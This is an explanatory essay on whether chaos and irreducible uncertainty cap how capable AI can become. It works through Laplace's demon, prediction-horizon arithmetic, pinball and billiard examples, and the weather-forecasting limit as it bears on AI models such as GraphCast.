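# Does the unpredictability of the world limit how capable AI can become?

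## What does it mean to say that the world limits AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn patterns from data and use them to predict things such as the next word of a text, the fold of a protein or the path of a storm. Most discussion of how capable these systems can become concerns their size, their training data and the computers they run on. A different argument concerns the world they have to predict. If some events are unpredictable to any learner, however intelligent, and if the patterns worth learning eventually run out, then performance on many tasks has an upper limit, and machines may never do much better than people at those tasks.

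The French mathematician Laplace described the opposite case in his *Essay on probabilities*. He imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and could calculate what followed from them. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as plainly as the past. His evidence came from astronomy. People had feared comets as signs of divine anger until Edmond Halley recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as a single body and predicted its return in late 1758 or early 1759. Laplace thought that a molecule of air follows a path just as fixed as a planet's orbit, and that only our ignorance makes the two look different. He wrote that the human mind would always remain infinitely removed from the intelligence he described.

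*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that some abilities have limits that no amount of intelligence can lift, including abilities people care about, such as predicting what a human brain will do. The essay, published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, defines a superintelligence as a system with unlimited cognitive ability, memory and computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics. Laplace's intelligence needs exact knowledge of the present, but any real predictor, including a superintelligence, has only approximate knowledge. In chaotic systems, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so a good approximation of the present gives a good forecast for a short while and is then almost useless for predicting the particular outcome. Heninger and Johnson allow that intelligence can still be useful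 in these systems, because the statistics of the outcomes are often predictable and a superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed.

### The argument in five premises

It is a long way from "not omniscient" to "not much better than people". To get there, the argument needs five premises.

1. Capability depends on prediction. Capability here means how well a system achieves goals across a range of tasks, and to achieve a goal a system must anticipate what its actions will bring about.
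2. No learner can remove all uncertainty about the future.
3. Learnable structure is finite. The world contains only so many regularities that a learner can find and use to predict.
4. Performance therefore has a ceiling: on each task there is a best result that any system could reach, given the information it could obtain.
5. The ceiling lies close enough to present human performance to matter.

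Many tasks reward good predictions, and some of those predictions are unavailable. This mild claim about how the world limits AI is much easier to defend than the strong version in an article in The Conversation. The article argues that solving a problem means understanding current conditions, predicting how the environment will change and anticipating the effects of one's own actions. It concludes that a growing intelligence would eventually be unable to improve its predictions, and so unable to grow further, which means physics would rule out a runaway AI. That conclusion is hasty, because a system that can no longer improve at long-range weather forecasting may still have a great deal to learn about chemistry.

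Few people dispute that some uncertainty is permanent. *Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) states formally that a predictor's finite precision limits its long-term predictions of unstable systems. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that so many variables interact in open environments that no physically possible computer could map and evaluate all the outcomes. This counts against a perfect planner, but a system can be far from perfect and still plan much better than a person.

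The essay *The Structure of Opacity* (2025) describes intelligence as the ability to exploit structure and to find out whether any is left. A superintelligence would find whatever shortcuts exist, but it could not create others. Although this structure is finite, there may be so much of it that people are still far from using it up.

So the first four premises can hold while the fifth fails. A ceiling can exist but be so far above anything people now do that it makes no practical difference, and the reasoning that establishes a ceiling does not show how high it is. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list six kinds of limit that would bind any intelligence, including the speed of light, the time that real experiments take, the finite precision of measurements and the existence of problems that no computer can solve. They concede that these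 limits do not easily settle whether a superintelligence could "cure" ageing or simulate a full human brain. They think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts large collectives of AI systems working together.

The forum post *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* reaches a similar conclusion by applying the argument to humans. If superintelligence is impossible because chaos is common and plans need predictions, then humans should be impossible too, yet they exist. To avoid this problem, a defender of the argument has to add that people have already found most of the regularity there is to find, without also ruling out the scientific progress that everyone expects people to go on making. The post considers this very difficult to show, and for the world as a whole it surely is. It is easier to show for a single domain. Someone could show that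 people can already predict nearly everything predictable about election outcomes without taking a view on new materials or drugs.

A long record of failure on a problem doesn't show whether the world's unpredictability is the obstacle. *The Structure of Opacity* gives the example of disease. Of roughly eleven thousand catalogued human diseases, about six hundred have an approved treatment. Much of that gap is unfinished science, which a better scientist could finish. Some of it may exist because it is hard to deduce how a whole body will respond to a drug, so somebody has to run the trial and wait. The two causes look the same from the outside, and often the only way to tell them apart is to look for a way to predict the drug's effect without a trial.

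### Two ways to have little headroom

Headroom is the gap between present human performance on a task and the ceiling. It can be small for two different reasons, which AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) illustrates with games.

Almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw in tic-tac-toe. No machine can do better than that against a competent opponent, because the game is so easy that people already play it perfectly. Chess left much more room for improvement. The best machine has beaten the best human since 1997, so even after centuries of study, human players were far below the best possible play. Nobody could have judged the size of that gap from how well grandmasters played.

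Pinball leaves little headroom for planning because it is too unpredictable. Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows by a factor of about five with each collision. Once the ball has bounced more than a few times, neither a person nor a machine can plan the next shot from the last one. The argument about AI depends on small headroom of this kind, where people perform badly and so would anything else. Headroom is also small in tic-tac-toe, but only because people can already play perfectly.

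Even so, a limit on predicting pinball does not by itself limit how well it can be played. A critic in the discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball* rightly objected that the calculation describes an idealised table with no player, so it cannot establish the limit of playing skill even for humans. AI Impacts itself notes that a machine could still outplay a person by reacting faster or by hitting the ball so as to avoid the most chaotic parts of the board. Both would raise the score without any improvement in long-range prediction. Evidence of a limit on prediction is therefore evidence of a limit on achieving a goal only when the goal cannot be reached without that prediction.

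AI Impacts points out that chaos may also reduce how much each extra unit of intelligence improves performance, well before anyone reaches the best possible performance. A task could have room for improvement, but performance could rise so slowly with intelligence that this room hardly matters in practice.

### Uncertainty depends on what the predictor knows

For most purposes, an event is unpredictable only relative to a body of information. Laplace made this point when he wrote that probability is relative partly to our ignorance and partly to our knowledge. Irreducible uncertainty is what remains for any predictor holding a stated body of information. Reducible uncertainty is what a better model, more computation or more data would remove.

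Forecasters often measure performance with the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, averaged over many questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better: a forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, while one who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

Suppose a factory has 1,000 machines, of which about 300 will break down this year, and that nobody knows anything that distinguishes one machine from another. The best available forecast is 30% for every machine. Each machine that breaks down then contributes (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 to the score, and each one that survives contributes 0.3² = 0.09. The expected average is

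0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21.

No forecaster with the same information can expect to do better. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The term (*p* − *q*)² is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and a better forecaster can reduce it to zero. Someone who says 10% in this factory should expect a score of 0.25, when 0.21 was possible. The term *p*(1 − *p*) does not contain *q*, so no choice of forecast affects it. A lucky guesser may beat 0.21 on a few machines, but not on average over many.

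Now suppose an engineer inspects the machines and sorts them into a group of about 294, of which 90% will break down, and a group of about 706, of which 5% will. The total number of breakdowns is still about 300. The best expected score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in the high-risk group and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 in the low-risk group. Weighting these by the size of the groups (29% and 71%) gives about 0.06. The floor has fallen by more than two thirds, although the machines haven't changed and the forecaster needs no more skill than before.

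A track record alone isn't enough to infer the limit on prediction. Suppose human forecasters in this factory score 0.21 year after year. That score could have any of three explanations. The machines' sensor logs may already contain everything an inspection would reveal, in a pattern people have failed to see. In that case, a better learner could reach 0.06 from those logs without any new measurements. Alternatively, the logs may contain nothing useful, so that only an inspection would improve the score. Or the breakdowns may depend on events that no inspection could detect, in which case 0.21 is the best possible score.

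More intelligence helps directly when existing data contains a pattern that nobody has noticed. When the information is missing, more intelligence helps only by obtaining it. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of particle physics. Physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator. That exception is significant because the limit on what a system can do depends on the information it could obtain. A system that builds better instruments can reach results that looked impossible with the old ones.

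Some information, however, cannot be measured by any instrument. Heninger and Johnson distinguish sources of error that better work can reduce from those it cannot, such as quantum uncertainty. Heisenberg's principle guarantees this uncertainty at the atomic scale, and chaos can amplify it until it affects visible motion. The Conversation's article raises the possibility that the universe only looks random to us, and that a sufficiently advanced intelligence would discover hidden variables that determine everything. Discovering them would still not give it the predictive power Laplace imagined, because it would also have to measure them without error, and in a chaotic system even a very small error eventually ruins the forecast.

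### Where people disagree

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that there are limits, and the disagreement is about where they lie and what they limit.

Some writers expect a low ceiling on AI's abilities in very important domains. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that superior intelligence gives less of an advantage as goals become more distant.

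Others accept that the world limits AI but think those limits are far above human ability. Genewein and colleagues hold this view, as does Amodei. He accepts that even very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only marginally further ahead, but thinks that many more talented researchers could speed up the major discoveries in biology tenfold or more. In an extreme example, a commenter on the copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* at LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI, imagines an AI that could do whatever ten trillion unusually smart people could do together, each running at a hundred times human speed. The commenter argues that this AI would not be omniscient but would still show that there is ample room above human ability. That seems right for science and engineering, though ten trillion people would predict a fair coin toss no better than one person would.

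A third group argues that intelligence is the ability to steer events towards a goal, rather than to predict them. On this view, a capable agent chooses plans that do not depend on forecasts it cannot make, much as a good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it.

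## Why does better measurement buy so little foresight in chaotic systems?

The rules of a chaotic system can be simple, and a forecaster may know them perfectly, but no forecaster has an exact measurement of the present. A short calculation shows how much a better measurement would help.

### The horizon formula

Call the error in the starting measurement *d*. On average the error multiplies by the same factor in every unit of time, so after a time *t* it has grown to

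*d* × e^(*Lt*).

The number *L* is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which small errors grow in the system. Let *D* be the largest error at which the forecast still beats a simple baseline, such as the historical average. The forecast stops being useful at the time *T* when

*d* × e^(*LT*) = *D*.

Dividing both sides by *d* and taking natural logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

*T* = (1/*L*) ln(*D*/*d*).

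The measurement error *d* appears only inside the logarithm. A tenfold better measurement replaces *d* with *d*/10, which adds ln(10)/*L*, or about 2.3/*L*, to the horizon. The next tenfold improvement adds the same amount, however much harder it is to achieve. Accepting a tenfold larger tolerance *D* also adds only about 2.3/*L*.

Saturn's potato-shaped moon Hyperion tumbles chaotically as it orbits. Berry (2001), in *Chaos and the semiclassical limit of quantum mechanics*, estimates that an error in its rotation grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) roughly every 100 days. Each tenfold gain in precision therefore extends the forecast by about 230 days. To predict ten years further ahead, astronomers would need almost 16 such gains, which means measuring the moon's rotation roughly 10^16 times more precisely.

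The exponent is a long-run average, and errors grow unevenly. Givental (2026), in *Indeterminism and classical mechanics*, notes that a single collision between gas molecules can occasionally shrink an error. The formula also sets no final limit, since the horizon keeps growing as *d* approaches zero. There is a final limit only if the starting error has a smallest possible size or if small errors grow faster than large ones, as they may in the atmosphere.

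### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger's pinball calculation, published by AI Impacts, shows where the exponential growth comes from. Three disks, each 2 cm in radius, stand at the corners of a triangle with 5 cm gaps between them. A ball moves without friction and bounces off them without losing speed.

Two parallel paths that approach a disk a tiny distance *d* apart strike it at points where its curved surface faces in slightly different directions. For a nearly head-on hit, the difference in angle is *d* divided by the disk's 2 cm radius. Reflection doubles that difference, so the paths leave at an angle of 2*d*/(2 cm) to each other and are 5*d* apart after crossing the 5 cm gap to the next disk. A glancing hit separates them further, so each bounce multiplies the distance between them by at least five.

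An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, grows by a factor of 5¹² in 12 bounces and reaches about 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one path could hit the next disk in the middle while the other missed it. Making the starting error a million times smaller would delay this by only about 8.6 bounces, which is ln(10⁶)/ln(5).

| Starting error | Comparable to | Bounces until the error reaches 2.4 cm |
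|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ m (1 mm) | a pinhead | 2 |
| 10⁻⁶ m | a bacterium | 6 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ m | an atom | 12 |
| 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ m | the quantum uncertainty of a billiard ball | 21 |
| 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m | the Planck length | 47 |

Heninger takes the size of an atom as the quantum limit on precision and concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces. That limit looks too strict. Heisenberg's principle restricts position and momentum jointly, and a heavy ball can have a very well-defined position without much uncertainty in its speed. For a 160 g billiard ball rolling at 1 m/s, Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, calculate a minimum uncertainty of 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ m at the next collision, about two million times smaller than an atom. If a pinball could start with that precision, it would stay predictable for about 21 bounces. Heninger's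 number changes, but his conclusion that prediction soon reaches a limit still holds, because two million times more precision adds only nine bounces.

### The same arithmetic in two simulations

Guinn (2020), in *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, tested the effect on an even simpler system. Each step squares the current value, *x*, and subtracts 1.9. Starting from 0.5, the value moves to −1.65, 0.82 and then −1.22, and it never settles into a repeating pattern. Guinn treated *x* as an object's position in metres and each step as one second, then compared the true path with a forecast whose starting position was slightly wrong. The horizon was the time at which the forecast was off by more than 50%.

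With a starting error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, the forecast lasted 49 steps. Making the measurement a million times more precise extended it to 74, so each tenfold gain in precision added about 4.2 steps. At that rate, 25 tenfold gains, which bring the starting error near the Planck length, should add about 104 steps, for a total of about 153. Guinn's result for a starting error near that length is close to this, at 3.14 times the original horizon, or about 154 steps.

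Guinn also simulated three bodies that attract one another by gravity, a famous chaotic problem. The forecast lasted 1,865 seconds with a starting error of 10⁻¹⁰ m and 10,394 seconds with an error of 10⁻³⁵ m. Making the measurement ten trillion trillion times more precise made the forecast last only 5.6 times as long.

### Where the starting error comes from

Some of the error comes from the forecaster's tools. Heninger and Johnson include the limited precision of instruments, numerical errors in computer simulations, and the use of theories outside the range in which they have been tested. Better engineering and better science can reduce all of these. Heat also adds random motion at small scales. An experimenter can reduce this motion by cooling the apparatus, but a weather forecaster has no equivalent method.

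Outside disturbances are harder to remove, because no system is fully isolated. Berry showed in the 1970s that a very small outside force is enough to disturb colliding balls, and Palmer restates the calculation in *A Deterministic Model of Free Will* (2025). If an outside force changes a ball's direction by a small angle, each collision multiplies that angle by roughly *l*/*R*, where *l* is the distance the ball travels between collisions and *R* is its radius.

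The gravity of a 70 kg person standing one metre from a billiard table accelerates a ball by about 5 × 10⁻⁹ m/s². If the ball rolls at 1 m/s and travels a metre between collisions, its direction changes by about 5 × 10⁻⁹ radians before the first collision. For a ball 3 cm in radius, each collision multiplies that change by about 33. After five collisions the change is about 0.2 radians, or 11 degrees, and the sixth makes the direction completely uncertain. *The Structure of Opacity* cites Berry's figure for bystanders as six or seven collisions, which is close to this rough estimate.

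Berry also considered the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe. According to Palmer, this gravity makes a ball's direction completely uncertain after around 50 collisions. A teaching note from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory gives about 60 collisions for air molecules.

In principle, a forecaster could account for the bystander's gravity by measuring where the person stands. But nothing shields a ball from gravity, so predicting a few more collisions would require tracking the furniture, then the traffic outside, and eventually matter too far away for anyone to measure. Better measurement can reduce this part of the error at first, but each further reduction requires information about weaker and more numerous influences.

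Quantum uncertainty, which no instrument can remove, matters most for small things. Albrecht and Phillips find that quantum uncertainty about what will hit what becomes significant within a single collision for molecules in air and water, after eight collisions for billiard balls, and after 25 for bumper cars.

Berry calls it misleading to say that chaos simply amplifies quantum randomness. He estimates that if the moon Hyperion were perfectly isolated, quantum effects would suppress its chaotic tumbling after about 37 years. But photons from the sun strike Hyperion constantly and unpredictably, and they destroy these delicate quantum effects almost at once, so the chaos continues. The suppression therefore doesn't help forecasters, because the sunlight that prevents it is itself an unpredictable outside disturbance.

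Guinn goes further and states that no measurement is possible below the Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m. The usual argument, which Givental repeats, is that measuring such a short distance requires light of an equally short wavelength. That light would concentrate so much energy in so small a space that it would form a black hole, and the result could never get out. The argument is plausible, but it relies on combining two theories and is not an established limit on measurement. Palmer points out that physicists still have no theory of quantum gravity that could settle the matter. Givental does not rely on the argument being valid, and he adds that a large object's centre of mass can have a more precise position than any of its atoms, because the atoms' uncertainties partly average out.

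The Planck length still helps show how little foresight even an extreme improvement in measurement would add. Givental simulated a ball on a square table, 4 m wide, with a round obstacle in the middle. He repeated the run with the obstacle's radius changed by 10⁻³⁵ m, roughly the Planck length. The ball started at 20 m/s, and the two paths visibly separated after nine seconds, at about the thirtieth bounce off the obstacle. The simulation leaves out friction, and Givental concedes that a real ball would stop before bouncing that often.

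### What stays predictable

In a chaotic system, we lose the ability to predict the particular outcome much sooner than the ability to predict the range of outcomes. In Guinn's system, the rule always keeps the value between −2 and 2. A square is never negative, so no later value can be below −1.9, and from then on no value can exceed 1.9² − 1.9 = 1.71. A rough measurement of the starting point is enough for this forecast, and a perfect one would hardly improve it.

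Often the frequencies are predictable too. A simulation that has lost track of the true path typically still visits each part of the range about as often as the true path does, so its averages can be right even if every individual step is wrong. Engineers rely on this when they calculate the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. The same applies to the weather. According to the PPPL note, butterflies cannot make it snow in New York in July, but they could change the number of rainy days from seven to six, or move the rain from 30 July to 28 July. Past the horizon, the best forecast therefore gives each outcome a probability equal to its long-run frequency.

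This works because many chaotic systems settle onto an attractor, a set of states that the system approaches from many starting points and then stays within. Some systems have several attractors, and the starting point determines which one the system reaches. *Unpredictability, Uncertainty and Fractal Structures in Physics* (2020) describes cases in which the boundary between starting points that lead to different attractors is a fractal, with detail at every scale. Near such a boundary, two starting points that look identical can lead to permanently different behaviour, so the forecaster may not know which set of averages to use.

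Even the averages can change over time. Heninger and Johnson call chaos non-stationary when its statistics drift unpredictably, which makes past frequencies a poor guide to future ones. They note that some patterns can persist even then, such as the way a turbulent fluid distributes its energy between large and small swirls. Finding such patterns takes intelligence rather than better measurement.

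### Slow chaos and no chaos

Many systems aren't chaotic. *What Do Bouncing Balls Tell Us About the Universe?* (2025) compares two frictionless billiard tables. On a square table, two balls that start very close together and move in the same direction are still close after 30 bounces. On a stadium-shaped table, which has two straight sides and two rounded ends, they have separated after six. The balls obey the same law of reflection on both tables, and only the shape of the table differs.

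In regular motion, errors typically grow in proportion to time. If a forecaster misjudges the speed of a clock by one second a day, the error is ten seconds after ten days. A tenfold better measurement keeps the forecast accurate for ten times as long, whereas in a chaotic system it would add only a fixed amount of time. *Integrability and chaos* (Masoliver and Ros, 2010) reviews the KAM theorem, a central result on the stability of planetary motion, which shows that much regular motion also survives a sufficiently small disturbance.

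How long a chaotic system stays predictable depends heavily on the time between the events that multiply the error. Givental estimates that in air, 35 collisions are enough to turn an error of 10⁻³⁵ m into a visible one, and a molecule goes through that many in about a hundred-millionth of a second. For the interstellar comet 3I/ATLAS, the events are distant encounters with stars, nearly 20 million years apart. It would take about 30 encounters, or some 600 million years, to turn the quantum uncertainty in the comet's path into an error as large as the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

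The planets' orbits are also chaotic, but errors in predicting them take millions of years to grow appreciably. Laplace drew his confidence in prediction from astronomy, where chaos is usually too slow to notice. He thought a molecule of air follows a path just as fixed as a planet's. Even if he was right, a forecaster with only approximate knowledge loses track of the molecule within a tiny fraction of a second.

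### From toy systems to superintelligence

Guinn concludes from the simulations that machines with vastly more computing power than people may be only marginally better at predicting and planning. The horizon formula is sound, but this conclusion doesn't follow from it.

Gains from better measurement look marginal when the comparison starts near the physical limit, but much larger when it starts from the precision people usually have. The simulations start from a measurement accurate to the width of an atom, far better than people manage in most situations. In Guinn's first system, each tenfold gain in precision adds 4.2 steps to the forecast horizon, so a forecaster who could measure only to the nearest millimetre would have a horizon of about 20 steps, compared with 49 with atomic precision. In the pinball example, the same improvement extends the horizon from two bounces to 12.

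In both simulations, the forecaster also knows the exact rule. Without the rule *x*² − 1.9, a forecaster could not calculate the next step even from a perfect measurement of the starting position. Much of science consists of finding such rules, and the simulations leave out that part of intelligence by design.

Guinn supports the conclusion with a second experiment, on chess. The chess program Stockfish searched for the best move in 100 half-finished games, looking at more and more possible positions. Guinn compared its choices with the best three moves from a search of 2³⁴ positions. Early increases in search helped a great deal, but searching 2³⁰ positions was no more likely to find one of those moves than searching 2²³. This is good evidence of diminishing returns to one method, but weak evidence of a ceiling on chess ability, because the standard of comparison came from Stockfish itself.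 Guinn also reports that AlphaZero, which uses a neural network, decisively beat Stockfish in a 1,000-game match, so there was still considerable room for improvement that deeper Stockfish searches had not revealed.

Guinn acknowledges that a small advantage in prediction can produce a large advantage in results. Guinn's example is a machine that dominates trading because it can predict the stock market five seconds further ahead than its competitors. A rival that could predict almost as far ahead would still lose money on every trade that depended on those five seconds.

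## Is there a fixed limit to weather forecasting, and has AI moved it?

Weather is the best-measured example of a limit on prediction, because forecasters publish predictions every day and soon learn whether they were right. Their forecasts have steadily improved. Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* reports that forecasters can now predict hurricanes up to eight days in advance, which seemed impossible a few decades ago. In 2019, Penn State said that daily forecasts were reliable up to nine to ten days ahead in the mid-latitudes, where most people live.

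Meteorologists often measure this range with the anomaly correlation. They map how far the forecast departs from normal for the time of year, and compare this with a map of how far the actual weather did. A score of 1 means the two patterns match exactly, and by convention a forecast counts as useful while its score stays above 0.6. The usual map shows the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about 5.5 km up, where the winds steer the storms below.

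### Why the horizon may be finite

In a simple chaotic system, each tenfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by the same amount, so there is no final limit. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz thought that better measurement would help less in the atmosphere. *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (Lorenz, 1969) proposed that some fluids follow exact laws but that no observer could distinguish them from fluids that behave partly at random.

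His reason was that the atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, and the small ones change faster. An error in the position of a thundercloud grows much faster than an error in the position of a storm a thousand kilometres wide. When forecasters observe smaller features, they extend the forecast only by the short time that errors in those features would have taken to spread to larger ones. Each further improvement therefore adds less time than the one before.

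Lecture slides from ECMWF (2017), the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, contain a short derivation. Let *k* be the number of waves that fit into a given distance, so a large *k* means small eddies, and let *E*(*k*) be the energy of motion at that size. The time an error takes to spread to eddies twice as large is roughly

*t*(*k*) = *k*^(−3/2) × *E*(*k*)^(−1/2).

If the energy falls off as *k*^(−*p*), then *t*(*k*) is proportional to *k*^((*p*−3)/2). Halving the size of the eddies doubles *k*, which multiplies the time by 2^((*p*−3)/2). In Lorenz's best-known case, *p* = 5/3 and this factor is 0.63. The total time for an error to spread from the smallest eddies to the largest is then a sum of steps, each 0.63 times as long as the next larger one, and it never exceeds 2.7 times the longest step, however many smaller steps we add.

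If *p* = 3, the factor is 1 and every step takes the same time, as in the simple logarithmic rule. The table compares the two cases, assuming that the final step, to the largest weather systems, takes five days.

| Steps between the smallest error and the largest weather systems | Horizon if *p* = 5/3 | Horizon if *p* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 days | 5 days |
| 2 | 8.1 days | 10 days |
| 3 | 10.1 days | 15 days |
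| 5 | 12.2 days | 25 days |
| 10 | 13.4 days | 50 days |
| No limit | 13.5 days | No limit |

Lorenz's argument depends on how energy is distributed across scales of motion. According to Rotunno and Snyder (2008), in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection is that he used an equation for two-dimensional flow while emphasising results for a 5/3 spectrum at the scale of large weather systems. At that scale the real spectrum is closer to *p* = 3, and it becomes shallower only below a few hundred kilometres. Lorenz's mechanism is therefore most convincing for small errors, and it doesn't settle how far ahead weather can be predicted. Lorenz (1975) similarly conceded that the general theory guarantees that predictability eventually decays, but not how fast.

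### Where the figure of two weeks comes from

Researchers usually estimate the limit by running a weather model twice from almost identical starting states. They treat one run as the real weather and the other as the forecast, a practice that Lorenz (1982) already described as common. Because both runs use the same model, the forecast follows exactly the same rules as the simulated real weather, and its only error is in the starting state.

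*What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?* (Zhang, Emanuel and colleagues, 2019) put the limit for day-to-day weather in the mid-latitudes at about two weeks, based on two of the most detailed global models of the time. The study used sets of forecasts from ECMWF's operational model, which divides the globe into cells about 9 km across, and pairs of nearly identical runs of an American model with 3 km cells. After critics questioned the method, *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) summarised the potential gain in forecast range as five days at best. That gain would require a nearly perfect model and a starting state with about a tenth of the present error.

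If a tenfold cut in error adds five days, errors are doubling about every day and a half. Under the logarithmic rule, a second tenfold cut would add another five days. Whether it would do so in the atmosphere depends on Lorenz's mechanism, the rapid growth of errors from small scales. According to Selz and Craig (2026) in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, today's starting errors are so large that they disturb the big weather systems directly. Lorenz's mechanism becomes the main problem only when those errors fall to about 10% of their present size. Tiny errors would then scramble the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours, spread outwards as waves in the air, and finally disrupt the largest systems after about two weeks.

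So the first tenfold improvement should bring almost its full benefit, and later ones should add very little. But this prediction comes from simulations, and other simulations give somewhat different limits. Vonich and Hakim, two atmospheric scientists at the University of Washington, cite twin experiments in which errors levelled off after 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. They also cite a study in which sets of forecasts kept some skill for about 23 days, because averaging many forecasts cancels some of their random errors.

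Wei Zhang and Zoltan Toth propose a much longer limit of 129 days, give or take seven. According to Physics World, they divide the energy in the atmosphere by the rate at which sunlight replaces it. Incoming light carries unpredictable quantum noise, and they argue that no information about the starting state can survive once all the energy has been replaced. This may be a valid outer bound, but it is a poor estimate of when forecasts fail, because the method deliberately ignores how errors grow. In a chaotic system, a small amount of noise can ruin a forecast long before most of the energy has been replaced.

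### What AI has improved

A conventional weather model solves the physical equations of the atmosphere step by step. An AI weather model instead learns from about 40 years of past weather to predict the atmosphere's state 6 to 24 hours ahead from its current state. To forecast further ahead, the AI model uses its own output as the next input.

Earlier researchers had good reason to doubt that forecasting from data alone would work. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that it would require about 10³⁰ years of records. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the past for a day almost identical to today and copy what happened next, and the limit applied mostly to that method. Neural networks can learn general patterns, including from similar weather in other parts of the world, so they need far less data.

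AI models now beat the best physics-based models on many standard measures. According to AI World's *The forecasting problem AI has solved, and the one it hasn't* (2026), Google DeepMind's GraphCast outperformed the leading operational system on 90% of 1,380 targets in 2023 and produced a ten-day global forecast in under a minute. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models have lower average error than physics-based models in forecasts up to ten days ahead, and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster once trained.

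The advantage is smaller for some variables and for extreme weather. Many of these models were trained to minimise squared error, which favours predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm could arrive in any of three places, the average is a weak storm spread over all three. Chen and colleagues cite evaluations in which such models located weather systems accurately but underestimated extreme wind and rain. This blurring affects pressure patterns high in the atmosphere least, and it affects humidity more. Newer models such as GenCast reduce the problem by generating many distinct forecasts.

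Unprecedented events are even harder to forecast. In *AI is good at weather forecasting. Can it predict freak weather events?*, University of Chicago researchers found that neural networks could not forecast events beyond the range of their training data. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that a model may still predict an event that is new to one region if it has learned from similar events elsewhere.

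Forecasts within the horizon can improve and take less computing without the horizon getting longer. In tests by Hassanzadeh and colleagues, Huawei's Pangu-Weather stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 9.3 days, and a similar model they trained did so for 9.1 days. These results show no sign of a large jump from Penn State's estimate of nine to ten days for forecasts in 2019, though the comparison is rough because that estimate doesn't come from the same test.

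### Good forecasts a month ahead, with hindsight

The most direct challenge to the two-week limit is *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025). It examines whether GraphCast could forecast much further ahead if it started from a better estimate of the atmosphere's state.

They started with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They ran a GraphCast forecast from an ERA5 state, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated how a small change in each starting value would alter the total error. They then adjusted the starting values to reduce that error and repeated the process many times. At first they fitted only two days of weather, then extended the period three days at a time.

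They did this for 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020, a year outside GraphCast's training data. At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error on average than forecasts from the original ERA5 states, and the smallest reduction was 77%. For 61 of the dates, they used more precise arithmetic and fitted 32 days of weather. These forecasts stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days and kept statistically significant skill for 33 days.

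These adjustments were no larger than the typical uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere. On average, they also made physical sense, because they strengthened a large tropical circulation that other evidence suggests ERA5 underestimates. Vonich and Hakim concluded that the large-scale atmosphere is probably predictable for at least a month, and that small-scale errors may affect it less than Lorenz believed.

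Nobody could have made these forecasts in advance, because the method uses the following month's weather to choose the starting state. If the adjusted states were closer to the truth, better instruments might one day find them without hindsight. But small changes to the starting state of a chaotic model can greatly change its forecast, so someone who knows the outcome can choose changes that cancel the model's errors.

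Vonich and Hakim tested for this by giving the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, since a more accurate starting state should help any good model. After four days, the adjustments had cut GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%, which was Pangu-Weather's largest gain. Some of the difference may be because Pangu-Weather accepts only part of the information in a GraphCast starting state, but much of the improvement still seemed specific to GraphCast.

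In their next study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and adjusted the model instead, again with knowledge of the outcome. Over ten days, across 36 dates in 2017, changing only the starting state reduced the error by 79%, changing only the model reduced it by 76%, and changing both reduced it by 80%. A model correction with 1,536 adjustable numbers, about 0.004% of the size of GraphCast, cut the error at day ten by 71%. A large improvement from adjusting the starting state is therefore weak evidence that the original starting state caused the error.

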